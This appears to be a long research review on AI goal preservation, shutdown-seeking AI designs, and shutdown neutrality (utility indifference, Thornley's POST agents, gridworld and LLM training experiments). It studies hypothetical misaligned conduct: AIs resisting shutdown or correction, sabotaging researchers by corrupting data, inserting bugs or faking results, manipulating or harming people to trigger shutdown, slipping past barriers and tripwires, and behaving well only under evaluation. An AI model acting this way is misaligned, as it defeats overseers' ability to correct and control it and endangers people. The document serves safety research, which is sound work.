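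*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a peer-reviewed paper, disputes that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue it. This is a good objection to the claim that abandoning a goal is always irrational. It has less force against predictions about a realistic agent, which ranks its plans by its present goal and will reject a change to that goal whether or not rationality requires it to. The objection also gives no reason to expect that an agent that does abandon its goal will then want to stop acting.

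### How goals might change anyway

Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or change its goals because others want it to. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function if that part takes up too much memory for how rarely it matters. For this reason, it could delete an instruction to shut down in a very unlikely emergency.

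Goals can also change because they were never precise. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Clarifying a vague goal through reflection can lead an agent to do less or much more. For example, an AI told to help everyone in an office might decide that they drink too much coffee. It might then make less coffee, or it might lock the kitchen and start reorganising their diets.

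A new model of the world could also leave an AI's old goal without a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. The agent then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan to achieve it, and might stall in the meantime.

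De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that it has five. A program searched for the matching between positions that let each model predict the other's moves and observations as accurately as possible. In the best of ten attempts, it matched each end of the corridor with the same end in the other model and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old ones, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right end. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models.

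Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world, and inputs are only a proxy for them.

No translation will work if the goal refers to something that doesn't exist. Chemists once believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. If a machine's goal is to remove phlogiston from a room and it learns that there is no such thing, every outcome scores the same. Like the nihilist machine, it then has no reason to continue and no reason to stop. If a translation exists but is bad, the machine gets a different goal and may pursue it just as hard.

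Further training can change an agent's goals without its consent. Even a realistic agent that would never rewrite itself may be unable to stop developers from adjusting its network. The new goals depend on what the developers reward, and people who train a system to do useful work have little reason to reward it for losing interest in that work.

### An AI that refuses to improve itself

An AI that wants to protect its goals may choose not to improve itself. Most accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But Salib, a law professor, argues that such an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor that people have to fear a more capable AI, which is that the successor might have different goals.

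A system can learn a goal that its designers didn't intend, as the CoinRun agent did. Salib cites another agent, which received rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. It learned to value the keys themselves, so in a new world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every available key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

The same could happen when an AI trains its own successor. Suppose an AI rewarded for making paperclips has come to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. It uses the same reward to train a stronger AI, which discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the original AI regards the result as a failure because it wanted bent metal. It can't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters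 that it doesn't know how to interpret. Exact copies would have the same goal, but if the goal is "metal that I bend", each copy becomes a competitor.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this danger, improve itself and pass its goals on to a successor. Salib expects it to recognise the danger first, since most people can understand the argument but few can improve AI. He thinks controlling a successor's goals is the hardest of the three, so he predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. His argument doesn't cover systems that are unaware of their own goals and that people use as tools to improve AI.

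An AI that refuses to improve itself for this reason still cares about its goals, which also give it a reason to keep running, so it has not withdrawn. It may interfere with other people's work, since a stronger AI built by humans would threaten its goals just as much as a successor it built itself. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware or fake results that lead to dead ends. They would also have a more immediate motive, because people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones.

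## Giving an AI the goal of being shut down

An AI that protects its goals usually has a reason to stay on. If shutdown is itself the goal, the AI will pursue it just as single-mindedly, and a more capable AI should achieve it sooner. Such an AI would seem to be useless, so most of the work on the idea concerns how to get useful work from it before it shuts down.

### From a tripwire to a design

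Martin and colleagues raised the idea in 2016, at the end of a paper in which they proved that an agent with only negative rewards seeks death. They wanted a better tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI when it crosses some limit. Designers normally have to specify the limit in advance, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way around it. An agent that wants to end itself needs no explicit limit, because once it was competent enough, it would destroy itself instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Martin and colleagues called the proposal tentative and warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

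Zhang (2023), in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, proposed an AI whose ultimate goal is to stop existing, with its programmers' task as a secondary goal. Mr. Meeseeks is a creature in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that finds existence painful and vanishes once it completes the one task it exists to do. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same proposal under the same name, and notes that the arrangement goes wrong in the cartoon when the task is too hard.

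Two academic papers develop the idea in more detail. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call their strategy "beneficial goal misalignment". Most alignment research tries to give an AI goals that match people's own, which are hard to define. Goldstein and Robinson instead choose a goal that is no use to people but is easy to define and reach, and arrange the AI's surroundings so that it has to do something useful to reach that goal. Conitzer, who presented his version at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, treats the shutdown goal as a failsafe in case a system turns out to be more powerful than its developers expected.

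### A button between two barriers

Conitzer's design has two barriers, one inside the other, with an off switch between them. The AI works inside the inner barrier and communicates with people through a restricted channel, such as text messages. Designers make the outer barrier as strong as they can but deliberately make the inner one weak, so that any AI close to becoming dangerous can get through it and press the off switch.

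Designers can give the AI a secondary objective, such as answering questions, to pursue if it fails to shut itself down. Alternatively, they can leave shutdown as its only goal and promise to turn it off in return for good work.

The shutdown mechanism depends on which capability worries the designers. If they fear hacking, Goldstein and Robinson suggest keeping the shutdown button in a safe that only a capable codebreaker can open. An AI that can't break the codes has to earn access by completing tasks, while one that learns to hack uses that skill to open the safe. If designers fear that the AI will get onto the internet, Conitzer suggests a public web page that triggers shutdown on the first visit. This would shut down the AI whether it went online by itself or talked a person into opening the page.

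The AI must find it easier to get itself shut down than to do the harm its designers fear. To guard against manipulation, Conitzer proposes puzzles about what other people believe and want. Solving these puzzles must be easier than manipulating the people the AI communicates with, or it will manipulate them first.

An AI that has something to hide has a reason to avoid setting off an ordinary tripwire. Under this proposal, the AI's goal gives it a reason to set the tripwire off, so designers don't have to outwit it. This is the proposal's main advantage, and it depends entirely on the AI having the right goal.

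The goal needs to be worded carefully. If the AI's goal is to press its shutdown button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources so that it can press it many more times. If its goal is only to be off, it may choose a destructive way to get there. Conitzer suggests combining the two into the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

### What Goldstein and Robinson expect to gain

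Goldstein and Robinson think that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Designers would struggle to define human flourishing, but they could define shutdown as the AI's computing use falling below some threshold. They could then train the AI in environments with a shutdown button and give it a large reward for pressing the button. The same goal would suit an AI that manages a business and one that writes code, so designers wouldn't have to find a new safe goal for each application.

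Goldstein and Robinson also expect a shutdown-seeking AI to avoid what they call entrenchment, in which an agent that has achieved its goal keeps using resources to make sure, like a coffee machine that never stops checking that the coffee is on the desk. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking. They add an argument from Descartes that any agent that is thinking can be certain that it exists, so it can't wrongly believe that it has already shut down.

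Both points are about what happens after the attempt. Beforehand, the AI has to predict whether the attempt will work, and it may want to improve its chances. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that fears it will get only one try and so thinks about disempowering humanity first. They reply that people might stop the takeover, so the AI would do better to make a reasonable attempt straight away. Suppose that a direct attempt works 90% of the time, that taking over first would raise this to 99%, and that a failed takeover would end the AI's chances. If a takeover succeeds half the time, taking over first gives the AI about a 50% chance of shutdown, so it makes the direct attempt. If a takeover succeeds 95% of the time, the chance is about 94%, so it takes over. The reply therefore doesn't cover an AI that people are unlikely to stop, which is the kind they most need protection from.

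Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI seeking temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. They think an AI seeking permanent shutdown has less reason to do this. But critics of the proposal have pointed out online that such an AI has a different reason to prepare, because somebody might turn it back on. It could deal with that risk by deleting its own code, or by attacking the people and power stations needed to run it.

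Goldstein and Robinson rate the goal's use as a tripwire after release as its greatest benefit. Nobody has to monitor the AI for a dangerous capability, because the AI would use the capability to shut itself down, and its owners would notice that it had stopped. One worry is that the AI would try to acquire dangerous capabilities in order to shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson answer that such capabilities help with most goals, so AIs with other goals would have just as much reason to acquire them. They add that designers should make honest work the easiest way for the AI to reach the shutdown button, and ensure that any other way would require a large leap in ability.

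### A theorem with four assumptions

Conitzer asks what would have to be true for the design to guarantee that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. He describes each system by its level in every relevant capability, and gives an informal theorem that rests on four assumptions:

- (a) For every dangerous set of capabilities, there is a lower set that is enough to get through the inner barrier.
- (b) Before creating a dangerous system, developers try one that lies between those two levels, and they finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
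- (c) That intermediate system immediately gets out and presses the button.
- (d) The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose hacking is the only capability that matters, it becomes dangerous at level 8, and a system can get through the inner barrier at level 5. Developers build a system at level 4, which stays inside and works. Their next system, at level 6, gets out and turns itself off. They stop there, so they never build a system at level 8. The proof generalizes this argument. If a dangerous system existed, developers would already have tested an intermediate one, seen it shut itself down, and stopped building more capable systems.

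Assumption (a) fails if designers overlook a capability. If a barrier can be passed only by hacking, an AI at level 4 in hacking will not get past it, however good it becomes at manipulating people through the text channel. Conitzer notes that developers might still be lucky if a capability they did anticipate emerges first and triggers a shutdown.

If capabilities jump, (b) is false. Developers who go straight from level 4 to level 9 have created a dangerous system without any warning. That system can also get through the inner barrier, so it may well press the button. But nobody has seen the goal work on a weaker system, and this one can also shut itself down in ways the designers didn't intend.

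A failure of (c) is harder to notice. An AI that could get out but doesn't looks like one that can't, so its developers will take the lack of a shutdown as evidence that they can safely build something stronger, which makes a tripwire that doesn't work worse than none. Goldstein and Robinson admit that their proposal doesn't help much with a related problem, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with a dangerous goal behaves well during testing so that people will release it.

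Assumption (d) is about people, who may respond to a shutdown by strengthening the barrier and carrying on.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, which Conitzer calls rather strong. He uses them to show how hard a foolproof set-up would be. He also considers a weaker claim, that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. He doesn't think this can be proved in general, because an AI that became more powerful than anyone intended might benefit people if it kept running. The shutdown goal may also make things worse by giving an AI a reason to do harm.

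### Harming people to get switched off

The main objection is that an AI that wants to be shut down, but can't reach the switch itself, has a reason to manipulate people into using it. This objection goes back to a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues, which Goldstein and Robinson discuss at length. The philosopher Elliott Thornley includes the concern in his statement of the shutdown problem, which requires an agent that doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. A shutdown-seeking AI fails the second condition by design.

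Manipulation could mean a persuasive argument, but misbehaviour may be quicker. Suppose that being off is worth 1 to an AI and that failing to get there is worth 0. If it works honestly, people turn it off after 50 steps with probability 0.95. If it causes serious harm, they turn it off after 10 steps with probability 0.7. The value of each plan is its probability of success, discounted for the delay:

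| Discount factor | Honest work | Causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.57 | 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.90 | 0.7 × 0.999¹⁰ = 0.69 |

The less patient AI causes harm and the more patient one works. They switch at a discount factor of about 0.992.

Even the more patient AI does better by causing harm if the task is long enough. If honest work takes 500 steps instead of 50, its value to that AI falls to 0.58, which is less than the value of causing harm. People most want advanced AI for long tasks like this, such as research projects.

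The example also assumes that the AI gets only one attempt. If it could try the other plan after the first failed, starting with harm would be worth 0.96 to the more patient AI and starting with work would be worth 0.94, so it would do harm first. To prevent this, people would have to withdraw the offer of shutdown from an AI that had misbehaved, which means leaving a harmful AI running.

Giving an AI the goal of being shut down reverses the usual effect of an off switch. An AI that wants to make staples and threatens people to get money for a factory risks being turned off, which would stop it from making staples. If a shutdown-seeking AI makes a threat, turning it off gives it what it wants. People also have good reason to believe that giving in will work, because an AI that is off can't continue the harm. Critics who make this point online add that the AI may cause actual harm if that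 is more convincing than a threat.

Greater patience can also give the AI a reason to delay shutdown. Suppose the AI could spend another 100 steps preparing, which would raise its chance of shutdown through honest work from 0.95 to 0.99. The preparation isn't worth the delay with a discount factor of 0.999, but it is with 0.9999. An AI patient enough to resist shortcuts may therefore be patient enough to rearrange its surroundings before it stops. Conitzer hoped to avoid this by asking the AI to shut down quickly.

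### How the proposal's defenders answer

Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as a sign that designers have built the AI's environment badly. They imagine an AI that is supposed to produce cute animal pictures but produces disturbing ones so that somebody will turn it off. Its owners turn it off, then adjust the next version so that it gains less from misbehaving than from honest work. One adjustment is a "slow shutdown". When the AI misbehaves, its owners cut its computing power until it is almost off and too weak to manipulate anyone, but they wait until later to turn it off completely.

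This answer is clever because it lets people stop the harm without immediately fulfilling the AI's goal. In the example, if harm led to full shutdown after 30 steps instead of 10, its value to the less patient AI would fall from 0.63 to 0.52, below the 0.57 for honest work. However, the AI must not count being almost off as success. If its goal is to get its computing use below a threshold, the owners have to keep its use just above that threshold.

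The answer also relies on trial and error. Goldstein and Robinson write that a shutdown goal lets people fail safely and try again. This is true of disturbing pictures, but if the quickest way to get switched off is an attack that kills thousands of people, anyone learning from the failure would do so only after those deaths. They also say that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective environment is possible. I think this misplaces the burden of proof. Anyone who relies on the design needs evidence that their own environment works, and the lack of a proof that every environment fails isn't such evidence.

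People could instead agree to turn the AI off as soon as it makes a credible threat. Goldstein and Robinson mention this option for an AI caught trying to disempower people. An AI that can get its way with a threat need not carry it out, so this policy would prevent a lot of harm. But it would also make threats the easiest route to shutdown, and the AI would stop doing useful work. Goldstein and Robinson recognise that their critics may combine the two complaints and argue that the AI is either unsafe or useless.

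A useless shutdown-seeking AI creates a risk of its own, because some firms would rather build a more dangerous AI that works. Goldstein and Robinson call this loss of usefulness a "safety tax" and suggest avoiding it by using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Developers would test their methods on these AIs, then release AIs with ordinary goals. The released AIs would have no reason to get themselves turned off, but they would also lack the tripwire, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge. They would have the usual reason to stay on, and tests on AIs that want to be shut down can't show how the same methods perform on AIs that don't.

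Conitzer proposes adjusting the barrier to deal with manipulation. If an AI can manipulate people but can't reach the button, the inner barrier is too strong, and designers should add an exit that any manipulator could use. The web page may be enough, since an AI that can get people to do what it wants can presumably get them to open a link. He concedes that designers may get some of these judgements wrong.

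This covers skilled manipulation better than crude misbehaviour. An AI doesn't need dangerous capabilities to insult customers, delete files or ruin its own project. If it is too weak to get through the inner barrier, these may be its best ways to get switched off. The harm would usually be small, but it would come from systems doing ordinary work, which are the ones the barriers are supposed to keep useful.

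### Time spent looking for the way out

Even an AI that never threatens anyone might spend its time trying to reach its shutdown button. Conitzer thinks today's language models might well do this if simply given the goal of being shut down. He doesn't consider the problem insurmountable, because designers should be able to make giving up after a short search and getting on with its task the AI's best option.

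Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 can either search for a way out or start the 50-step job, which is worth 0.57 to it. It initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the barrier has a weakness it can exploit. If there is one, each step of searching has a 20% chance of finding it. Every failed search makes a weakness less likely, and after 12 failures the chance that the next step will succeed is about 1.3%. Another search is no longer worth the delay, so the AI starts the job.

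This result depends on using a barrier that an AI either gets through quickly or never gets through, as Conitzer recommends. If the barrier is a puzzle that takes years to solve, the search may remain worthwhile for much longer. People might also depend on the AI by the time it succeeds.

The AI's behavior also depends on how its designers combine shutdown with work. If they make work a condition of shutdown, the AI has a reason to start once searching for another way to be shut down looks less promising. If work is a secondary objective and shutdown takes absolute priority, even a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a way to shut down outweighs any amount of work, and the AI may never start. Designers would have to give the task enough weight to compete with a small chance of shutdown, but more weight also gives the AI more reason to finish the task before it shuts down.

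### Credit for approaching the button

Training can also reverse the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward meant for an end also goes to the steps that lead there. Developers can easily cause this by accident. They often train a reward function on people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and people tend to prefer a clip that ends closer to success, so the trained function rewards being close to success.

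The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and has only a small chance of moving on at each step. The next state gives a reward of -1 per step, and from there the agent can go on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and then sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states. If the goal gives 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, this policy yields an average reward of about 0.97 per step.

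Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under this function, going round earns only about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of this kind has the same effect in their example if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

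They apply the idea to shutdown in an informal argument. If people want an agent to shut down, they will see steps towards shutdown as progress, and a reward function trained on their judgements may give credit for those steps. The agent can collect this credit only while it is on, so it may have a reason never to finish shutting down.

Even a small reward for staying near the shutdown button can stop an agent from pressing it. If an agent receives a single reward of 1 for shutting down and 0.05 for every step it spends beside the button, then with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting there forever is worth 5, so it doesn't press. It presses only if its discount factor is below 0.95. The problem disappears if the agent also receives a reward of 1 for every later step it is off, because pressing is then worth about 100. Most training code doesn't count those later steps, so designers would have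 to add them.

Some evidence for the mechanism comes from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent has to climb a ladder and get a key to complete the level. The game then ends and no more reward is available. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the function gave it credit for a position from which people expected success. This closely resembles an agent waiting beside its off switch, although nobody in the experiment was trying to make the agent shut down.

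### Teaching an AI exactly this goal

Goldstein and Robinson's training scheme rewards an AI for pressing a button that shuts it down, but they point out that the AI may learn a goal slightly different from being shut down. It might come to value the button itself and disable the connection between the button and its own power supply, so that it could press the button and stay on. It might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, and then want people to keep restarting it. To avoid the fixation on the button, they suggest building the goal deeper into the learning process, for example with the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

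An AI could also learn the goal correctly but apply it too narrowly. If only one of its many training environments contains a shutdown button, it may learn to press the button there and not look for one elsewhere. Or it may have a strange idea of what counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that regards all similar systems as parts of itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure every part is off.

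Telling a language model in plain words to shut down doesn't avoid these problems, because the instruction is only one influence on what it does. Conitzer gives the example of a model whose earlier training taught it to complete every objective. If this model were told to shut down quickly, and to pursue a secondary objective only if shutdown failed, it might postpone shutdown until it had done the secondary task as well as possible. A model might also appear to pursue the right goal in all its evaluations but do something else outside them.

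Conitzer describes a further complication, in which an AI with this goal knows that many similar systems are in its position. On some theories of rational choice, it should help them shut down before it shuts itself down, because its decision to help is evidence that they will decide to help it. This could lead it to act on the world when its designers wanted it only to press the button. The designers could specify that it must shut down without help from other AIs, but only if they anticipated the problem.

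An AI might also build other AIs to help with its task, and these might not share its goal of being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that its creations would pose the same risks to it as ours pose to us, so it would want to make them safe and would probably give them shutdown goals too. I find this unconvincing, because the AI only needs its creations not to interfere with its own shutdown and has no reason to care what they do to people afterwards. Zhang concedes that harmful successors would be a failure of the tripwire.

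Neither Goldstein and Robinson nor Conitzer reports experiments, so it is unknown how often training would instil the intended goal. Mistakes may also be hard to correct. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because it would be less likely to shut down without it. They argue that this doesn't matter because the AI would still let people turn it off, which is true if it has the intended goal. But an AI that learned to value pressing the button, or waiting beside it, would have the same reason to resist correction and wouldn't let people turn it off.

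## Making an AI neutral about shutdown

An AI with a preference about being shut down has a reason to interfere with the decision, either by keeping people away from its off switch or by making them use it. Many researchers therefore want an agent that leaves the decision to its operators. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) also requires the agent to do useful work.

An AI that always did what people want would shut down whenever they wanted, and so would an AI with a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, treats these traits as the first two lines of defence and neutrality about shutdown as a third, in case both fail. Neutrality would therefore have to work even in an AI that cares only about paperclips.

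Thorstad does not require complete neutrality. He drops the requirement that an agent never encourage its own shutdown, because encouraging it might be right when the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In an early proposal called utility indifference, designers add a correction term to the agent's utility function that makes shutdown worth as much to it as continuing. Stuart Armstrong developed the idea, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. Suppose a coffee machine expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button and 2 if somebody does. The correction adds 8 if the button is pressed, so the machine gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

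If the correction is 7.9, the machine does slightly better when nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If the correction is 8.1, the machine has a reason to get somebody to press the button. A correction that starts out right also becomes wrong if the machine's prospects improve and nobody updates it. But a small error gives the machine only a small incentive. With a gap of 0.1, reducing the chance of a press from 50% to 10% is worth 0.04, so the machine won't tamper if it would lose more than that by doing so.

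Even an exact correction has flaws. Soares and colleagues found that it gives the machine no reason to keep the button working, so the machine won't repair a wire that comes loose. Thornley adds that such agents behave as if certain that nobody will shut them down. They will start a project that takes ten years to produce results even if people will almost certainly shut them down next week.

Soares and colleagues also found that the machine can increase its expected utility by choosing when somebody presses the button, which they call managing the news. Suppose the kitchen is open on half of all days, and the machine gets a utility of 10 on an open day and 0 on a closed one, so it expects 5 on average. If it arranges for somebody to press the button only on closed days, it gets 10 on every day it keeps running, and the correction raises its utility on the other days to 10 too. Its expected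 utility doubles even though it makes no more coffee, so it still has a reason to influence the button.

### Why an exact balance is hard to keep

Thornley's first theorem covers a wide class of agents, including many that don't maximise a utility function. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. If it has a preference about whether the button is pressed, it will reliably try to bring about the outcome it prefers instead of leaving the button alone.

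Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the coffee machine leaves it alone, 10% if the machine tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. With a correction of 7.9, the outcome is worth 10 if the button isn't pressed and 9.9 if it is. Leaving the button alone is then worth 9.95 on average, trying to prevent a press 9.99 and trying to cause one 9.91, so the machine tries to prevent a press.

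The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and wants better chances of outcomes it prefers. Its preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It must rank two options the same way whatever else is available, and not care how probability is divided between outcomes it values equally. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no objection to tampering in itself and that tampering uses no time or resources.

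Designers could try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent that loses reward for blocking the button might learn to avoid only that method, and later build a decoy button or mislead people about what it is doing. Its dislike might also be too weak to keep it from tampering when it finds an unusually good way to achieve its goal.

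The second theorem concerns agents with complete preferences. If such an agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and, for runs of the same length, prefers more facts to fewer. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover between zero and five facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

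The third theorem drops the assumption that tampering takes no resources. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If an extra step with no discoveries makes no difference to it, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Designers could make the agent impatient, but an agent that ignores the future isn't very useful.

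An agent with complete preferences is therefore neutral about shutdown only when it values a shorter run and a longer run exactly equally, and almost any change in its prospects would make it prefer one to the other.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley tries to avoid this by giving up complete preferences. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens in one run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

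Suppose a coffee machine can choose between a short run that makes one cup, a long run that makes two, and a long run that makes four. A machine that maximises cups chooses the four-cup run. A POST machine rejects the two-cup run, because a better run of the same length is available, and chooses at random between the other two. It would still choose at random between them if the better long run made 400 cups.

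Giving each run a single score can't represent these preferences, because the short run would have to score the same as both long runs, and one long run has to score higher than the other. A critic might worry that the machine could swap the four-cup run for the short run, then the short run for the two-cup run, and end up worse off, which would give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the machine can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

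Thornley argues that outside simple test environments, a competent agent will never be certain how long its run will last. Whether it allows or resists shutdown, it will give some probability to every length, so it is choosing between gambles. He argues that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything to make one length more likely, which he calls neutrality. If he is right, an agent that chooses run lengths at random won't necessarily resist shutdown half the time.

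In his example, a misaligned agent can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in either case, so it always allows shutdown.

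Comparing short and long runs separately doesn't settle every choice. If an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running, the first option is better in a short run and the second is better in a long run. Thornley shows that under some further conditions, the agent adds up an option's values across the different run lengths without weighting them by how likely its action makes each length. If both lengths count equally, the first option scores 1 + 1 and the second scores 0 + 3, so the agent waits for the $3. It behaves like someone who saves for the future but is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at any moment.

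### When a neutral agent might still resist

The argument requires that allowing shutdown be better for the agent for at least one run length and no worse for any other. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting shutdown takes time and energy that the agent could have used to make paperclips. An exception is an agent that accidentally blocks its shutdown button by building a factory on top of it, because that is the most convenient site. To guard against such cases, he suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down.

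A less obvious exception is an agent that treats surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects to make 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and survives. Resisting is then better if the run is long, so neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving with almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, an agent reasoning this way would put so little effort into resisting that its chance of avoiding an early shutdown would rise only from 10% to 10.01%.

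Managing the news is a problem here too. In another of Thornley's examples, a neutral agent builds, in advance, a robot that will resist shutdown only if the agent's prospects turn out to be good. More of the agent's long runs are then profitable, which raises their average value from 2.5 to about 3.3, while short runs are still worth 2. Thornley answers that the agent must be able to bind itself in advance and that doing so will take resources. If both lengths count equally, building the robot is worthwhile unless it takes more than about 0.4 from the value of every run, so his answer depends on making such commitments use enough resources to outweigh the gain.

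Neutrality also depends on what counts as shutdown. Thornley defines it as receiving a particular signal, so a neutral robot will still wait for traffic to pass instead of letting a car destroy it. Cutting the robot's power without sending the signal also counts as damage, and the robot may have the same reason to prevent it as it has to avoid other damage.

### Training agents to vary the length of their runs

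To train a POST agent, researchers place it in the same environment many times and lower its reward if it keeps choosing the same run length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. Thornley et al. tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that collected coins in gridworlds, which are small maps of square cells.

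Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks in more varied gridworlds. In one, the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. A button gives it an extra step, which lets it reach a coin worth 4 instead. The reward for a coin is

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, c is the coin's value and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose it chose the short run in its first four attempts. In the fifth, the best short run gives a reward of 0.81 and the best long run about 1.23. Dividing by m removes the advantage of the long run's larger coin.

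Cullen and colleagues trained the agents in 976 gridworlds and tested them in 200 with new designs. They measured neutrality by how randomly the agents chose between lengths, on a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). The agents scored about 0.75, roughly equivalent to a fixed 79–21 split. They also collected about three quarters of the coins available for the length they chose, which was 11% or 18% better than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training worlds too closely.

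A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a larger experiment with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 prompts, each offering four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen chose a long run with a probability of 99.5% and Llama with a probability of 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50% on new kinds of task, and the models almost never chose a bad run.

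The researchers then tested whether this random choice led to neutrality when the outcomes were uncertain. In 500 further prompts, a model could raise the chance of being shut down later rather than sooner. Doing so always raised its expected score overall but lowered its score for each run length, as in the paperclip table. Training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

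This is encouraging, because the models had practised only on choices whose outcomes were certain. But a neutral agent should never choose to influence shutdown in this test, and a model that acted on these probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time. Llama was also reluctant to influence shutdown in control tests where doing so improved its score for every length, so it may partly have learned to avoid the option instead of weighing what it would lose. The test measured the models' probabilities for labelled answers, so it doesn't show what either model would do during a long task with real tools.

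Mao proposes training an AI to be indifferent to its own existence. Mao scored 600 AI-written texts for language that accepts an ending and found that training on 500 artificial examples increased such language, but did not test whether the training changes how a model responds to shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that a POST agent gives up too much performance. In the gridworld with the two coins, an ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the long run offered 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51. The absolute loss can grow without limit, but when the two lengths are equally likely, it is never more than half of the most the agent could have collected. The usefulness score doesn't count this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

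He likens the agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will have more money that way whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the POST agent ignores its ability to extend its run.

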